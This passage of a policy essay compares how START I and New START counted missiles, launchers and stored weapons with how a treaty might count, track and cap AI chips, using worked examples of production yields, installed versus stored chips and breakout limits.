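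The cost of restoring a chip is a better test than whether it has been destroyed, because no conversion is completely irreversible. Even a tanker can become a bomber again if its owner has a factory and enough time. That risk was acceptable under SALT II because satellites had a good chance of seeing the change. Nobody would see a chip being restored, so a treaty on chips would have to rely entirely on restoration being difficult. It could remove a disabled chip from the count only if restoring it would cost at least as much, and take at least as long, as obtaining a new chip of the same speed. A cheat would then gain nothing by restoring the disabled chip instead of obtaining a new one. Missing memory would probably meet this standard, and fuses would if the maker opened its designs to inspection, but software limits and missing cables would not.

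START I's rule for cruise-missile bombers suggests a penalty for restoring disabled chips. If inspectors found one restored chip, every chip disabled by the same method could count toward the limit again until the owner showed that the others were different. This would give owners a strong reason to choose a method they could defend. But one engineer's mistake could put a country hundreds of thousands of chips over its limit overnight, so the treaty would need a grace period for destroying the chips or disabling them properly.

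## The point in production at which an item starts to count

The treaties also had to specify when a newly built weapon started to count. If counting starts late, a country can accumulate uncounted weapons in its factories, but if it starts early, the total includes unfinished objects, some of which will never work. START I, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, set a starting point for each kind of item, and New START changed only the one for silos.

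| Item | Starts to count under START I | Under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Missile | When it first leaves the factory | Same |
| Mobile launcher | When it first leaves the factory | Same |
| Silo | When the owner finishes digging and pouring concrete, or 12 months after digging begins, whichever comes first | When the owner first installs and closes the door |
| Submarine tube | When the submarine first enters the water | Same |
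| Heavy bomber | When its airframe first leaves the assembly building | Same |

Satellites have a good chance of seeing a submarine enter the water or a bomber leave its assembly building. Without the 12-month deadline for silos, a country could have dug a field of them, stopped just before finishing the concrete, and completed them all at once later.

START I also treated a new silo or submarine tube as holding a deployed missile as soon as it started to count. A new Trident submarine had 24 tubes, and START I attributed eight warheads to each Trident II missile. The boat would therefore have added 192 warheads to the American total on the day it entered the water, before it carried any missiles. Under New START, the tubes would have counted toward the limit of 800 launchers that day, but the warheads would have counted only after the Navy loaded them.

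### First stages and canisters

New START kept START I's rule that the first stage counts as the missile when the stages are stored separately. A country with 100 separately stored first stages and 60 second stages was therefore counted as having 100 missiles. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the rule applied to every existing American missile type.

A country could have stockpiled solid rocket motors, the main part of a missile's first stage, and assembled the stages in a crisis. START I did not count the motors, but for mobile missiles it allowed them only at missile factories and at declared sites that made, stored or tested motors. Once a motor had its nozzle attached, it could be only at a missile factory or a test site, and it could leave the factory only as part of an assembled stage or missile.

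Other missiles travel in a launch canister, a closed tube from which they are also fired. START I treated a canister as containing a missile from when it first left the plant that loaded it until the country launched the missile or removed it for elimination. Training models and museum pieces were exempt. A country that kept empty canisters would therefore have had to count them as missiles, and after test-firing a mobile missile it had to destroy the canister.

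### Monitors at the factory gate

Permanent monitoring of factory gates began under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American monitors watched the plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet monitors watched one at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Each side could keep up to 30 people at the other's plant around the clock. Magna was never a START I site, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Under START I, the Americans monitored Votkinsk from January 1995 and a plant at Pavlograd in Ukraine for less than five months. The Russians had the right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, until April 2001.

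Under the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to START I, the host had to declare, at least 30 minutes before anything large enough to be or contain a missile arrived at the gate, whether it was or contained one. The monitors read the serial number on each declared missile or canister. They measured canisters from outside, at points the host chose, and could not open them. If the host said that a vehicle held no missile, the monitors could measure it, weigh it or look inside, whichever the host chose. A vehicle too small or too light to hold a missile could leave without further inspection.

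START I used monitors at factory gates only for mobile missiles and the American Peacekeeper, which it treated as mobile for this purpose, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. A spare silo missile is little use without a silo, and satellites could count silos. Both a mobile missile and its launcher could be hidden, so counting missiles as they left the factory mattered more. Watching one factory's gate could not reveal a second, secret factory, so each side could also inspect certain other plants at short notice for covert assembly.

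New START dropped the permanent monitors. On 21 October 2009, the two governments agreed on how to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, according to a US cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START I, said the monitoring dated from a time when Americans feared large numbers of spare missiles and launchers. He added that this "has proven not to be a genuine worry", in remarks quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. New START still counted missiles from when they left the factory. It relied on the 48-hour notice and on serial numbers, which it required for all missiles instead of only mobile ones.

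### From wafer to rack

A 30 cm silicon wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H100's. The foundry or a contractor tests the dies and cuts them apart, and the packaging plant adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only to those that pass. Manufacturers then mount each package on a module with its power supply and put the module in a server.

Early in production, there are few sites to watch. TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips, according to notes to a draft AI treaty on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of HBM and find no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale. For data centres, at the other end of the chain, they cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000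 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents.

The site numbers for modules and servers in this table are guesses.

| What exists | Who holds it | Sites to watch | What escapes if counting starts here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer | Foundry, usually TSMC | Two or three for most AI chips | Unfinished wafers |
| Tested die without memory | Foundry or testing contractor | A few more | Untested wafers |
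| Package with memory | Packaging plant, usually TSMC's | A handful | Bare dies and loose memory |
| Module | Contract manufacturer | Perhaps dozens | Packages in stock or transit |
| Server | Server maker | Perhaps dozens | Loose modules, including spares |
| Installed rack | Data-centre owner | Hundreds of large sites, thousands of small ones | Everything in warehouses or transit |

Counting chips only once they are installed in racks would be the worst choice, because at the end of 2025 it would have left out the roughly four million H100-equivalents that were probably still waiting to be installed.

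Most published proposals would start tracking chips much earlier. Six of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include production tracking. Their own scheme tracks each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and they cite Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* as one source of the idea. Baker's sketch from the same year also relies on chip accounts that inspectors can verify. Scher and colleagues want production tracking so that nobody can smuggle new chips out of the monitoring system. The website's notes suggest starting with memory production and logic die fabrication, then covering packaging, testing and server assembly. If monitoring proved infeasible, the fallback would be to ban the production of new AI chips.

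Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking works, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins, because no new chips could reach unmonitored owners. Existing chips would enter the count mostly through declarations, as existing missiles did.

An object can be tracked without being counted, as rocket motors were under START I. A chip could start to count when the finished package leaves the plant where it has its final test, just as a missile starts to count when it leaves the factory gate. That is the first point at which the chip's speed and memory are both settled, and there are still few sites to watch. Before then, dies and memory would be tracked but would not count toward a country's allowance.

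### Ten thousand wafers

An example shows how far a wafer count and a package count can diverge. Its percentages are all invented because foundries closely guard their real yields.

| Step | Share that passes | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on 10,000 wafers, 60 on each | | 600,000 |
| Test on the wafer | 70% | 420,000 |
| Packaging | 95% | 399,000 |
| Final test | 98% | 391,020 |

Counting every die on the wafers would give a total of 600,000 chips, 53 percent more than the plant delivers. The treaty could instead multiply the number of dies by the expected overall yield of about 65 percent, but yields tend to rise as a plant gains experience. If the share of dies passing the first test rose from 70 to 80 percent, the same wafers would produce 446,880 chips, and a count based on the old yield would miss 55,860 of them. A dishonest plant could hide the same number by reporting 70 percent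 when it had achieved 80. That many chips would fill five data centres of the smallest size that satellites reliably find.

Rejected dies need monitoring too, because a die with too many faults for an H100 may still work in a slower chip. Whether a die has "failed" therefore depends partly on what its maker plans to sell.

A package count can also fall well short of the number of chips a country could soon have. Suppose 420,000 dies pass the first test, as in the table, but the plant receives enough memory for only 320,000 of them. It delivers about 298,000 chips and keeps 100,000 good dies in stock. The package count leaves those dies out, although they could become 93,000 chips within weeks of the memory arriving.

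### Which part should stand for the chip

The first stage was a good stand-in for a missile because each missile has exactly one, each stage belongs to only one type of missile, and stages are very hard to hide. The logic die meets the first two conditions reasonably well. An H100 has one and a B200 has two, and a maker can't use an H100's die in a B200. But dies are very easy to hide. An H100's die weighs about 1.5 grams before packaging, so ten thousand of them would weigh about 15 kg and fit in a suitcase, which the monitors at Votkinsk didn't need to check.

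Monitors at a chip plant would have to rely much more on records than on checks at the gate. They would need the number of wafers started, the test result for every die, and a serial number that the maker could burn into each die's fuses. Foundries would object because these records reveal their yields and because the same plants make phone chips for other customers. The countries that hosted START I monitors also had secrets to protect, but those monitors could identify a missile's type just by measuring the outside of its canister. Monitors at a chip plant could not determine the number of good dies on a wafer from any outside measurement.

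Memory is a worse stand-in for the chip because the number of stacks varies from chip to chip. An H100 uses five and a B200 uses eight, so a thousand stacks could go into 200 H100s or 125 B200s. Memory deliveries are still a good check on the die records. In the example, packaging 420,000 H100 dies takes 2.1 million stacks. A plant that secretly packaged another 60,000 dies would need 300,000 more stacks, and the memory makers would have records of those sales.

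The check fails if the plant already has memory that nobody declared. Huawei reportedly stockpiled both TSMC-made dies and foreign memory before American controls cut off the supply. A treaty's first data exchange should therefore cover bare dies and loose memory as well as finished chips, even if only finished chips count toward the limit. Any die that inspectors later found outside a declared site could count immediately as a finished chip.

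The canister rule would transfer more easily to AI chips. Inspectors could assume that a closed eight-chip server holds eight chips until its owner opens it. An owner who had moved some of the chips elsewhere would then have a reason to report the move, because otherwise those chips could be counted twice against it.

### How counting ends

START I counted a mobile missile until its owner destroyed it by an agreed procedure, but let owners choose how to make silo and submarine missiles inoperable. New START set elimination procedures for all solid-fuel missiles, which focused on the first stage. The owner could blow up its motor, burn out the fuel and cut the case open or in half, or wash out the fuel and crush or halve the case. A missile also stopped counting if it was fired, in flight or on a test stand, lost in an accident, or damaged so badly that repair would be impractical, including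 because of cost.

Using a chip does not consume it, so chips have no equivalent to the firing of a missile. Chips do fail, but a failed chip is often repairable. Data-centre operators commonly replace the whole module and return the faulty one to the maker, who may find that only a connector or a power component has broken. New START's test of whether repair is impractical would work for chips if the maker or an independent laboratory applied it. A failed chip should stay in the count until one of them finds that repair is impractical.

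Destroying the logic die after recording its serial number is the scrapping equivalent of destroying the first stage. The owner could keep the board, the cooling parts and any salvageable memory.

The missile rule would do the most damage if it were applied to lost chips. A crashed bomber or a sunken submarine leaves evidence that the other side can usually check, whereas a missing crate of chips looks the same whether a thief took it, a clerk miscounted or a government moved it to a secret data centre. If a treaty let owners write off half a percent of their chips as lost each year, a country with 5 million H100s could remove 25,000 a year from its account, enough for two data centres at the satellite detection threshold. Lost chips should therefore keep counting against the country that reported them missing until someone finds them or proves that they no longer exist. This is hard on an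 honest owner who has been robbed, but it would give governments a strong reason to guard their warehouses.

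## Deployed and non-deployed weapons, installed and stored chips

Missiles spend some time away from their launchers, in workshops, storage bunkers or railway wagons. START I and New START both set their main limits on "deployed" missiles but defined the term differently. A chip treaty would immediately face the same question of what counts as deployed, since about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was probably not yet installed.

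### Silos that START I treated as full

START I defined "deployed" mostly by the launcher. Under the treaty's annex *Terms and Their Definitions*, published by the US State Department, deployed launchers included every silo not used for testing, training or space launches, and every missile tube on a submarine that had entered the water. The treaty text, also published by the department, adds that each deployed launcher "shall be considered to contain" one deployed missile, so even an empty silo counted as holding one. Only launchers on trucks and trains could become non-deployed by losing their missile.

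Under START I, a missile removed for repair and not replaced still counted as being in its silo while it stayed at the base. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* explains that a silo under demolition also counted as loaded until the work was done. This meant that a side couldn't lower its total by emptying silos before a count, and didn't have to account for every trip to the workshop.

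Over time, START's count of deployed launchers diverged from the actual forces. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, lists launchers that still counted as "deployed" although they no longer held ballistic missiles, including the empty Peacekeeper silos and the 96 tubes on the four Trident submarines converted to carry cruise missiles. With the emptied Minuteman III silos, these total 196 launchers, or about 12 percent of the treaty's ceiling of 1,600. The fact sheet appeared while the administration was asking the Senate to approve New START, so the department had a reason to emphasize the old treaty's anomalies, but they follow directly from the treaty's text.

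START I could count submarine missiles in storage as deployed. Suppose a submarine with 24 tubes went into overhaul and the Navy moved its missiles to a bunker that already held 16 spares. The treaty still treated the tubes as full, so 24 of the 40 missiles in the bunker counted as deployed. Nobody could have identified which 24, because the missiles were identical and the US State Department's *Notification Protocol* called for identifier data only on missiles for mobile launchers.

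### What New START counted as deployed

Under New START, a launcher counted as deployed only if it held a missile. Test launchers, training launchers and launchers at space launch sites counted as non-deployed even when loaded. When a crew removed a missile for any reason, both the missile and the launcher became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to notify the other side, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Loading a missile also required a notice. Every missile had a unique identifier, so each side could use the shared database to track an individual missile from silo to workshop and back.

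A bomber counted as non-deployed while at a repair or production plant. The rules kept one old-style fiction, under which American bombers awaiting conversion or scrapping at Davis-Monthan, an air base in Arizona, counted as deployed at their former bases until the work was done.

The table compares how the two treaties count one submarine when it goes into a long refuelling overhaul. The United States expected to have up to two Trident submarines in such an overhaul at any time. The table assumes 24 tubes and, for New START, four warheads on each missile.

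| Count | Submarine in service | Submarine in overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| START I, delivery systems (limit 1,600) | 24 | 24 |
| START I, warheads (limit 6,000) | 192 | 192 |
| New START, deployed missiles and bombers (limit 700) | 24 | 0 |
| New START, warheads (limit 1,550) | 96 | 0 |
| New START, launchers and bombers (limit 800) | 24 | 24 |

When a submarine goes into overhaul, its 24 missiles go into storage and no longer count toward New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so the United States can load 24 others elsewhere. The submarine's launch tubes still count toward the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, because the Navy will fill them again when the overhaul ends.

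### Why New START had a second cap

In July 2009 the two presidents agreed on two central limits, one for delivery vehicles and one for warheads. Their negotiators added a third, on deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, to limit how far either country could "break out" of the treaty by filling empty launchers.

The third limit works because a missile is useless without a launcher:

Missiles ready to fire = the smaller of (missiles owned, launchers owned)

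A country with 800 launchers and 2,000 missiles in storage could load only 100 more than the permitted 700, an increase of one-seventh. To load more, it would have to build new launchers, which would take time and be visible to satellites. In 2014, the United States planned to use its allowance of 100 non-deployed launchers and bombers for 54 ICBM launchers, six bombers and 40 tubes on two submarines in overhaul, which would by then have 20 working tubes each.

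New START could leave stored missiles without a numerical limit because, as the Arms Control Association notes, they matter less strategically when empty launchers are scarce. Both treaties also banned systems for rapid reload, since a launcher that could be quickly reloaded would have been as useful as two launchers.

START I capped one group of stored missiles, those for mobile launchers. Each side could have no more than 250 of these non-deployed missiles, of which at most 125 could be for launchers on trains. Each side could also have no more than 110 non-deployed mobile launchers. A launcher on a truck can be hidden, so the negotiators limited the missiles as well as the launchers. The treaty set no overall limit on stored missiles for silos and submarines.

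Under the second cap, the number of launchers limited the number of missiles, but an owner could still add stored warheads to missiles already in their silos because this required no empty launchers.

### When a chip is installed

Whether a chip treaty needs to distinguish installed from stored chips depends on what it limits. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of operations or as a processing speed. A stored chip performs no operations, so a treaty that limits operations can leave it out, but one that limits speed must specify whether a chip counts while it cannot be run.

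By analogy with New START, a chip could count as installed if it is in a server with enough electricity and cooling available to run it, whether or not it is switched on. Every other chip would count as stored, and a spare would be a stored chip set aside to replace one that fails. No published proposal uses these definitions.

A server that its owner has switched off would still count as installed, because an operator can switch it on again in minutes. The draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would require owners to power off any AI hardware whose use inspectors can't check well enough, but that rule governs use and leaves the chips in place. To remove chips from the installed count, an owner would have to take them out of the racks, just as a missile had to leave its silo to stop counting as deployed under New START. Removal would be easy to show. Scher and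 Thiergart point out that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking equipment to operate, so a pile of chips on a table is plainly not working.

Chips in a rack with power but no network connection should also count as installed. The 72 chips in one of NVIDIA's GB200 racks are linked to each other by fast connections, and at half speed they could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over four months. A missing network connection would also make little difference under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which treats AI chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together.

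For boards in repair, START I's counting fiction seems better than New START's accuracy. Under New START's approach, removing a faulty board would make its chips stored and its slot empty, and someone would have to report the change. Servers fail often, so most reports would concern boards that went back a few days later. A treaty could instead count a removed board's chips as installed until the owner puts another board in its slot, and as stored after that. This would also prevent the owner from lowering its installed count by pulling boards the day before an inspection.

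The hardest case is a finished hall full of servers that is waiting for its grid connection. Its chips are stored by the definition above, but connecting the power could make 100,000 of them installed in an afternoon. START I would have counted the hall as full once its concrete had set, which seems too early when a connection may be years away. Counting should start when any supply on the site can run the racks, including the backup generators, because an owner in a hurry would not wait for the grid. The treaty should also require notice well before counting starts.

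### The powered slot as the chip's launcher

If a chip is like a missile, the obvious counterpart to the launcher is a powered slot, a rack position with the electricity and cooling to run a server. For the second cap to work, new slots have to be slow to build and hard to hide.

Data centres are currently slow to build, at least in the United States. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that his problem was a lack of "warm shells to plug into", meaning buildings ready for the hardware, rather than a lack of chips (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). Amazon expected about $3 billion worth of NVIDIA GB300 racks a month and was keeping some in warehouses because certain sites lacked power, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, which draws on a Business Insider report of October 2026.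 The report doesn't show that all the new racks are idle, and Amazon defended holding finished hardware close to where it will be used.

Each of these racks can draw up to 142 kW. If each costs about $4 million (a rough guess), $3 billion buys 750, and Amazon would need around 107 MW of new rack power every month to switch them all on. Singh's *What are dark GPUs* (2026) explains that grid connections can take years. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* cites a Bloomberg estimate that a third to a half of the American data centres planned for this year would be late or never built.

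A determined builder can be much faster. xAI built Colossus, its first data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. Four months is a short time to respond to a treaty violation, but long enough to notice one of that size.

Slots are also less specialized than silos. START I required that launchers for an existing type of missile be unable to launch any other type without conversion. A slot can hold any server that its power and cooling can support, so it has no fixed capacity in H100-equivalents. A treaty would probably have to measure slots in kilowatts, but the same power would allow more computing as chips became more efficient.

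The other difference is that chips can run in makeshift places. The arms treaties addressed a similar problem with "soft-site launchers", which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos. START I confined these to test ranges and space launch sites and gave each side 60 days to eliminate the rest, while New START didn't count them toward its limit of 800. A chip treaty could likewise forbid running AI chips outside declared buildings. This ban would be hard to enforce for a few hundred chips in a container but fairly easy for 100,000.

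### One holding under three caps

Suppose a country declares the following stock. All the chips are H100s, so each counts as one H100-equivalent.

| Where the chips are | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Running servers | 880,000 | Installed |
| Switched-off servers with power available | 60,000 | Installed |
| Racks with power but no network | 20,000 | Installed |
| Boards in repair, not yet replaced | 20,000 | Installed |
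| Racks in a finished hall with no power | 100,000 | Stored |
| Warehouses, including spares | 300,000 | Stored |

The country has 980,000 installed chips and 400,000 stored ones. It also has 70,000 empty powered slots, for a total of 1,050,000 slots. The caps in the next table are invented. The last column shows how many chips the country could run if it broke out of the treaty and filled every slot the treaty had let it build.

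| What the treaty caps | Cap | Country's count | Running after breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips only | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | 1,380,000 |
| All chips equally | 1,000,000 | 1,380,000 | 1,000,000, since it must first dispose of 380,000 |
| Installed chips and powered slots | 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 | 980,000 and 1,050,000 | 1,100,000 |

A cap on installed chips alone is the weakest of the three. The country is 20,000 chips under the cap today, and it may keep buying chips and building empty halls. If it chose to fill those halls, it would be 38 percent over the cap.

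Counting all chips equally closes that route and makes the hard cases irrelevant, since a chip counts the same in a server, on a workbench or in a crate. The register in Scher and colleagues' draft counts chips whether or not they are powered. A pallet of 100 H100s in a warehouse is a covered cluster just like a running one, and broken or surplus chips count as functional until the coalition certifies their destruction. Governments would have 120 days to submit the register, with serial numbers where available, and would update it at least every 90 days. But the register is an inventory. If it also served as a ceiling, every chip in the pipeline would use up a company's allowance. Amazon's racks would count for months before doing any work, and an owner would have to choose between a running chip and a spare for it. Negotiators could raise the ceiling to 1,380,000 to make room for the pipeline,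 but then the country could lawfully run all 1,380,000 chips.

The double cap modelled on New START does not limit stored chips, but it still holds the breakout to 10 percent. If the country connects its finished hall to the grid, its slots rise to 1,150,000 and its installed chips to 1,080,000, which breaches both caps. To stay within them, it would have to take 80,000 chips out of service and dismantle 50,000 slots before connecting the hall.

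### Chips that move in faster than missiles

The main objection to treating stored chips leniently is that they are easy to install. A crew loading a missile into a silo needs a special vehicle and has to work in the open, and START I also limited the loading equipment at each base. By contrast, a technician can roll a rack of 72 chips off a lorry and into a building without being visible to satellites. According to NVIDIA, xAI began training at Colossus 19 days after the first rack arrived.

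Part of the reply is that installing chips quickly helps only while there are empty slots. Under the double cap the country has 70,000 empty slots, and once those are full, more take months to build. The electricity company would also notice the slots being filled, even if satellites didn't, because 70,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 100 MW.

New START's five-day reporting deadline would have to change, however, because ten thousand newly installed H100s could finish a prohibited training run before the notice was due. Scher and colleagues would require approval and 14 days' advance notice for any transfer of AI chips. To cover newly installed chips, the definition of a transfer would have to include a move from a storeroom to the next hall.

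A second reply is that extra chips, unlike extra missiles, pose no immediate threat, because a large training run takes weeks or months, which gives the other side time to respond. This argument is reasonable for training but much weaker for running finished models, where extra chips are useful immediately.

Neither reply covers replacement, which is the chip version of adding warheads to missiles already in their silos. Suppose the 300,000 chips in the warehouses are of the GB200 generation, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. They need as much power as 432,000 H100s. If the country replaces that many H100s with the new chips, it loses 432,000 H100-equivalents and gains 750,000. Its installed total rises to almost 1.3 million, 30 percent over the cap, without adding slots or changing its electricity use. The new racks use liquid cooling, so halls built for air-cooled servers would need new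 pipework first, but newer halls already have it.

The double cap is therefore safe only while stored chips are no better than installed ones, which is rarely true for long in this industry. START I offers a fix. Its negotiators could not rely on a launcher limit for mobile missiles, so they limited the stored missiles too. If the treaty in the example also capped stored chips at 200,000 H100-equivalents, the gain from a swap would fall from 318,000 to about 85,000. Owners would have to buy chips closer to the date when they could switch them on, which Amazon, for one, would dislike, but they would lose far less than if the treaty counted every chip equally.

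## Where stored and spare items may be kept

A cap on stored missiles or chips limits how many a country may hold, but not how close they may be to the silos or server halls where they would be installed. Article IV of START I limited this proximity, mostly by requiring spare missiles to be kept away from launchers.

### Lists, distances and spares in START I

The U.S. Department of State's text lists ten kinds of place where a non-deployed missile could be, including factories, repair shops, storage sites, elimination sites, submarine bases and test ranges. A missile could also be in transit between them for up to 30 days. Non-deployed mobile launchers had a separate list of nine entries, and neither missiles nor launchers could be anywhere else.

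If American satellites had photographed one missile canister at an ordinary Soviet army depot, its location alone would have made it a violation under a closed list of permitted sites. With only a numerical cap, the United States would have had to show that this missile took the total over the limit, which would have required knowing where all the others were.

The 100 km rule kept missiles away from the launchers they fitted. Factories, repair shops, storage sites and loading sites for a type of land-based missile had to be at least 100 km from any base for that type, and from any place that built, repaired or stored mobile launchers for it. The rule applied only when the types matched, so an old depot for intermediate-range missiles near a silo base could store a type of long-range missile that the base did not use. A similar rule kept the nuclear weapons for bombers 100 km from the air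 bases of conventional bombers.

A missile convoy can cover 100 km in a few hours, so the distance alone didn't delay a return to service by much. It probably mattered more that the convoy had to travel in the open, where satellites might detect it.

Each silo base could keep spare missiles for routine replacement. For each type of missile, it could have either two spares and six sets of emplacement equipment, which lowers missiles into silos, or four spares and two sets. An American base with 150 Minuteman III silos could therefore refill at most four of them, or 2.7 percent, from its own stock. Bases for mobile missiles could keep two spares of each type, stored apart from any spare launchers.

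START I also banned systems for rapid reload. The U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* defines rapid reload as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours, or a mobile launcher in less than four, after a missile has left it. The treaty limited each side to 30 vehicles that could load a mobile launcher in the field.

Finally, each side could have no more than 50 storage and repair sites for missiles, which made inspection manageable. At New START's later rate of eight visits a year to sites without deployed weapons, inspectors would need about six years to visit 50 sites and more than sixty years to visit 500.

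Most of these rules did not apply to submarine missiles. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* confirms that the treaty did not limit the number of spares a submarine base could hold. Presumably the negotiators worried less about these spares because a submarine has to return to port to reload.

### What New START kept

| Rule | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of permitted sites | Yes | Yes |
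| Longest transit | 30 days | 30 days |
| Ban on rapid-reload systems | Yes | Yes, in an agreed statement |
| Distance between depots and bases | 100 km for land-based missiles | None in its articles |
| Spares at a silo base | Two or four of each type | No limit in its articles |
| Storage and repair sites | 50 | No limit in its articles |

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* thus kept the rules that made it a violation to have a missile outside the permitted locations, and dropped most of those that slowed the return of stored missiles to service. Hudson Institute's *Does New START Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs* objected that each side could now keep an unlimited number of reload missiles. A reply on the website russianforces.org, *New START on rail-mobile ICBMs* (2010), called the critics' scenarios crazy.

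The critics worried mainly about mobile launchers, and the ban on rapid reload answers that concern fairly well. They had a stronger case on silos, though they half conceded it. They recalled that Soviet planners had prepared to decontaminate and reload silos over a few days. That was too slow to count as "rapid" under START I's 12-hour definition, so only the treaty's limit on spares and its 100 km rule hindered it. New START's articles contain neither provision. But this gap would have mattered only after a nuclear exchange had begun, and the Arms Control Association notes that each side still had to report where its stored missiles were and open those sites to inspection.

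### Permitted places for chips

Baker's hypothetical scheme would allow data-centre-quality chips only in production facilities, data centres, storage facilities and elimination facilities, or in time-limited transit between these. START I's list also included repair shops, which Baker's omits even though operators would need them every day.

To check a storage site, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. A dishonest operator could claim that any missing chips had been shipped that morning. Baker therefore suggests a minimum holding period between receiving a chip and sending it on, an idea he takes from nuclear inspections.

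The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. Large data centres would keep their current locations and owners. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The draft sets no fixed number of sites like START I's 50, but the coalition's technical body could order a country to use fewer if it had too many to monitor.

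This is close to the opposite of START I's separation. Missiles had to stay away from launchers, whereas chips would move into buildings with power and cooling. Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation still makes a breakout harder, because other states can watch chips more easily when they are together and can disable them if necessary. That is a reasonable trade for a treaty that controls what chips do. It's a poor one for a treaty that relies on stored chips being slow to return to service. (They also cite START I as having barred ICBMs from space-launch sites. In fact it allowed a few there, but kept those sites at least 100 km from missile bases.)

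A closed list would also be less strict for chips than it was for missiles. A single missile at the wrong depot was a violation, but the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites. A government could scatter 15,000 H100s in a thousand batches of 15. The draft forbids splitting up chips to evade the rule, but inspectors who found one batch would have to show that it was part of a scheme.

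START I's 30-day transit limit is too long for chips. A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, based on figures from Scher and colleagues that assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed. An owner with a secret data center ready could therefore divert a shipment, finish a prohibited training run and still deliver the chips on time. A limit of about a week would be enough for air freight. The draft requires 14 days' notice before any transfer, so inspectors could watch the loading and the arrival. Baker would add cameras for the journey.

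### How long stored chips take to return to use

xAI's Colossus gives two rough installation speeds. Training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. If all of the first 100,000 chips were in place by then, which is unlikely, crews installed about 5,300 a day. xAI says it later added another 100,000 in 92 days, or about 1,100 a day, though some of that time must have gone on power and cooling. The speed in a hall that already has both is probably somewhere in between.

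The estimates below are for H100s going into one site. They use those two installation speeds and assume 64 chips per rack and 20 racks per lorry.

| Step | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Transport over 100 km | 8 lorries, under a day | 78 lorries, about a day |
| Installing and networking the racks | 2 to 9 days | 19 to 92 days |
| Power and cooling, if already there | No extra time | No extra time |
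| Power and cooling, if not | Weeks to months | About four months at Colossus's pace |

Installation and networking share a row because Colossus's figures don't separate them. Networking is a large part of the work. Each chip in a cluster like Colossus has its own network card, so 100,000 chips need at least 100,000 links to the first layer of switches, and many more between layers of switches. An owner who only wanted to run trained models could skip much of this and start using each rack as soon as it had power.

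The distance to the store hardly matters. Moving the store from next door to 100 km away adds about a day to a process that takes weeks, and moving it to another continent adds little more. The servers for 100,000 H100s weigh about 1,600 tonnes, which would take a cargo 747 roughly 15 flights to carry.

These speeds are also for a single site. A country with ten half-empty data centres could install 10,000 chips in each at the same time and have all 100,000 running in two to nine days. Chips spread across sites would be less useful than a single cluster for one large training run, but just as useful for most other work.

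### Barriers that work better than distance

The other side cares about how much warning it gets:

Warning time = time to return to service − time before anyone notices

If 100,000 chips take 19 days to install and the other side finds out after 14, it has five days to react before the work is finished. Putting the store 100 km away would raise that to six days, while an alarm on the day the chips leave the store would raise it to 19.

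Sealed storage is therefore more useful than distant storage, provided that a broken seal triggers an alarm at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this kind of work on a large scale, with more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, according to a passage quoted by Scher and colleagues.

A lack of powered slots causes the longest delay in putting stored chips to use, about four months on Colossus's record, wherever the chips are kept. A weaker version of the cap on slots would forbid an owner from storing chips at any site with more than a few empty slots, but the owner could still move them by lorry to another site that had room.

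Storing chips outside their servers would also help, at least for older models, because reinstalling them takes time. The H100's SXM module bolts onto a board. If fitting and testing one takes half an hour (a guess), 100,000 of them would take 50,000 hours, or about two and a half working weeks for 500 technicians. But in NVIDIA's GB200 servers the chips are soldered to the board, so the owner could remove only whole trays, which can be slid back in quickly.

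A chip treaty could keep fast switches and cables away from stored racks, as START I kept nuclear weapons away from conventional bombers. This would be less effective than it seems, because ordinary data centres buy similar equipment and a government could build up a second set without raising suspicion.

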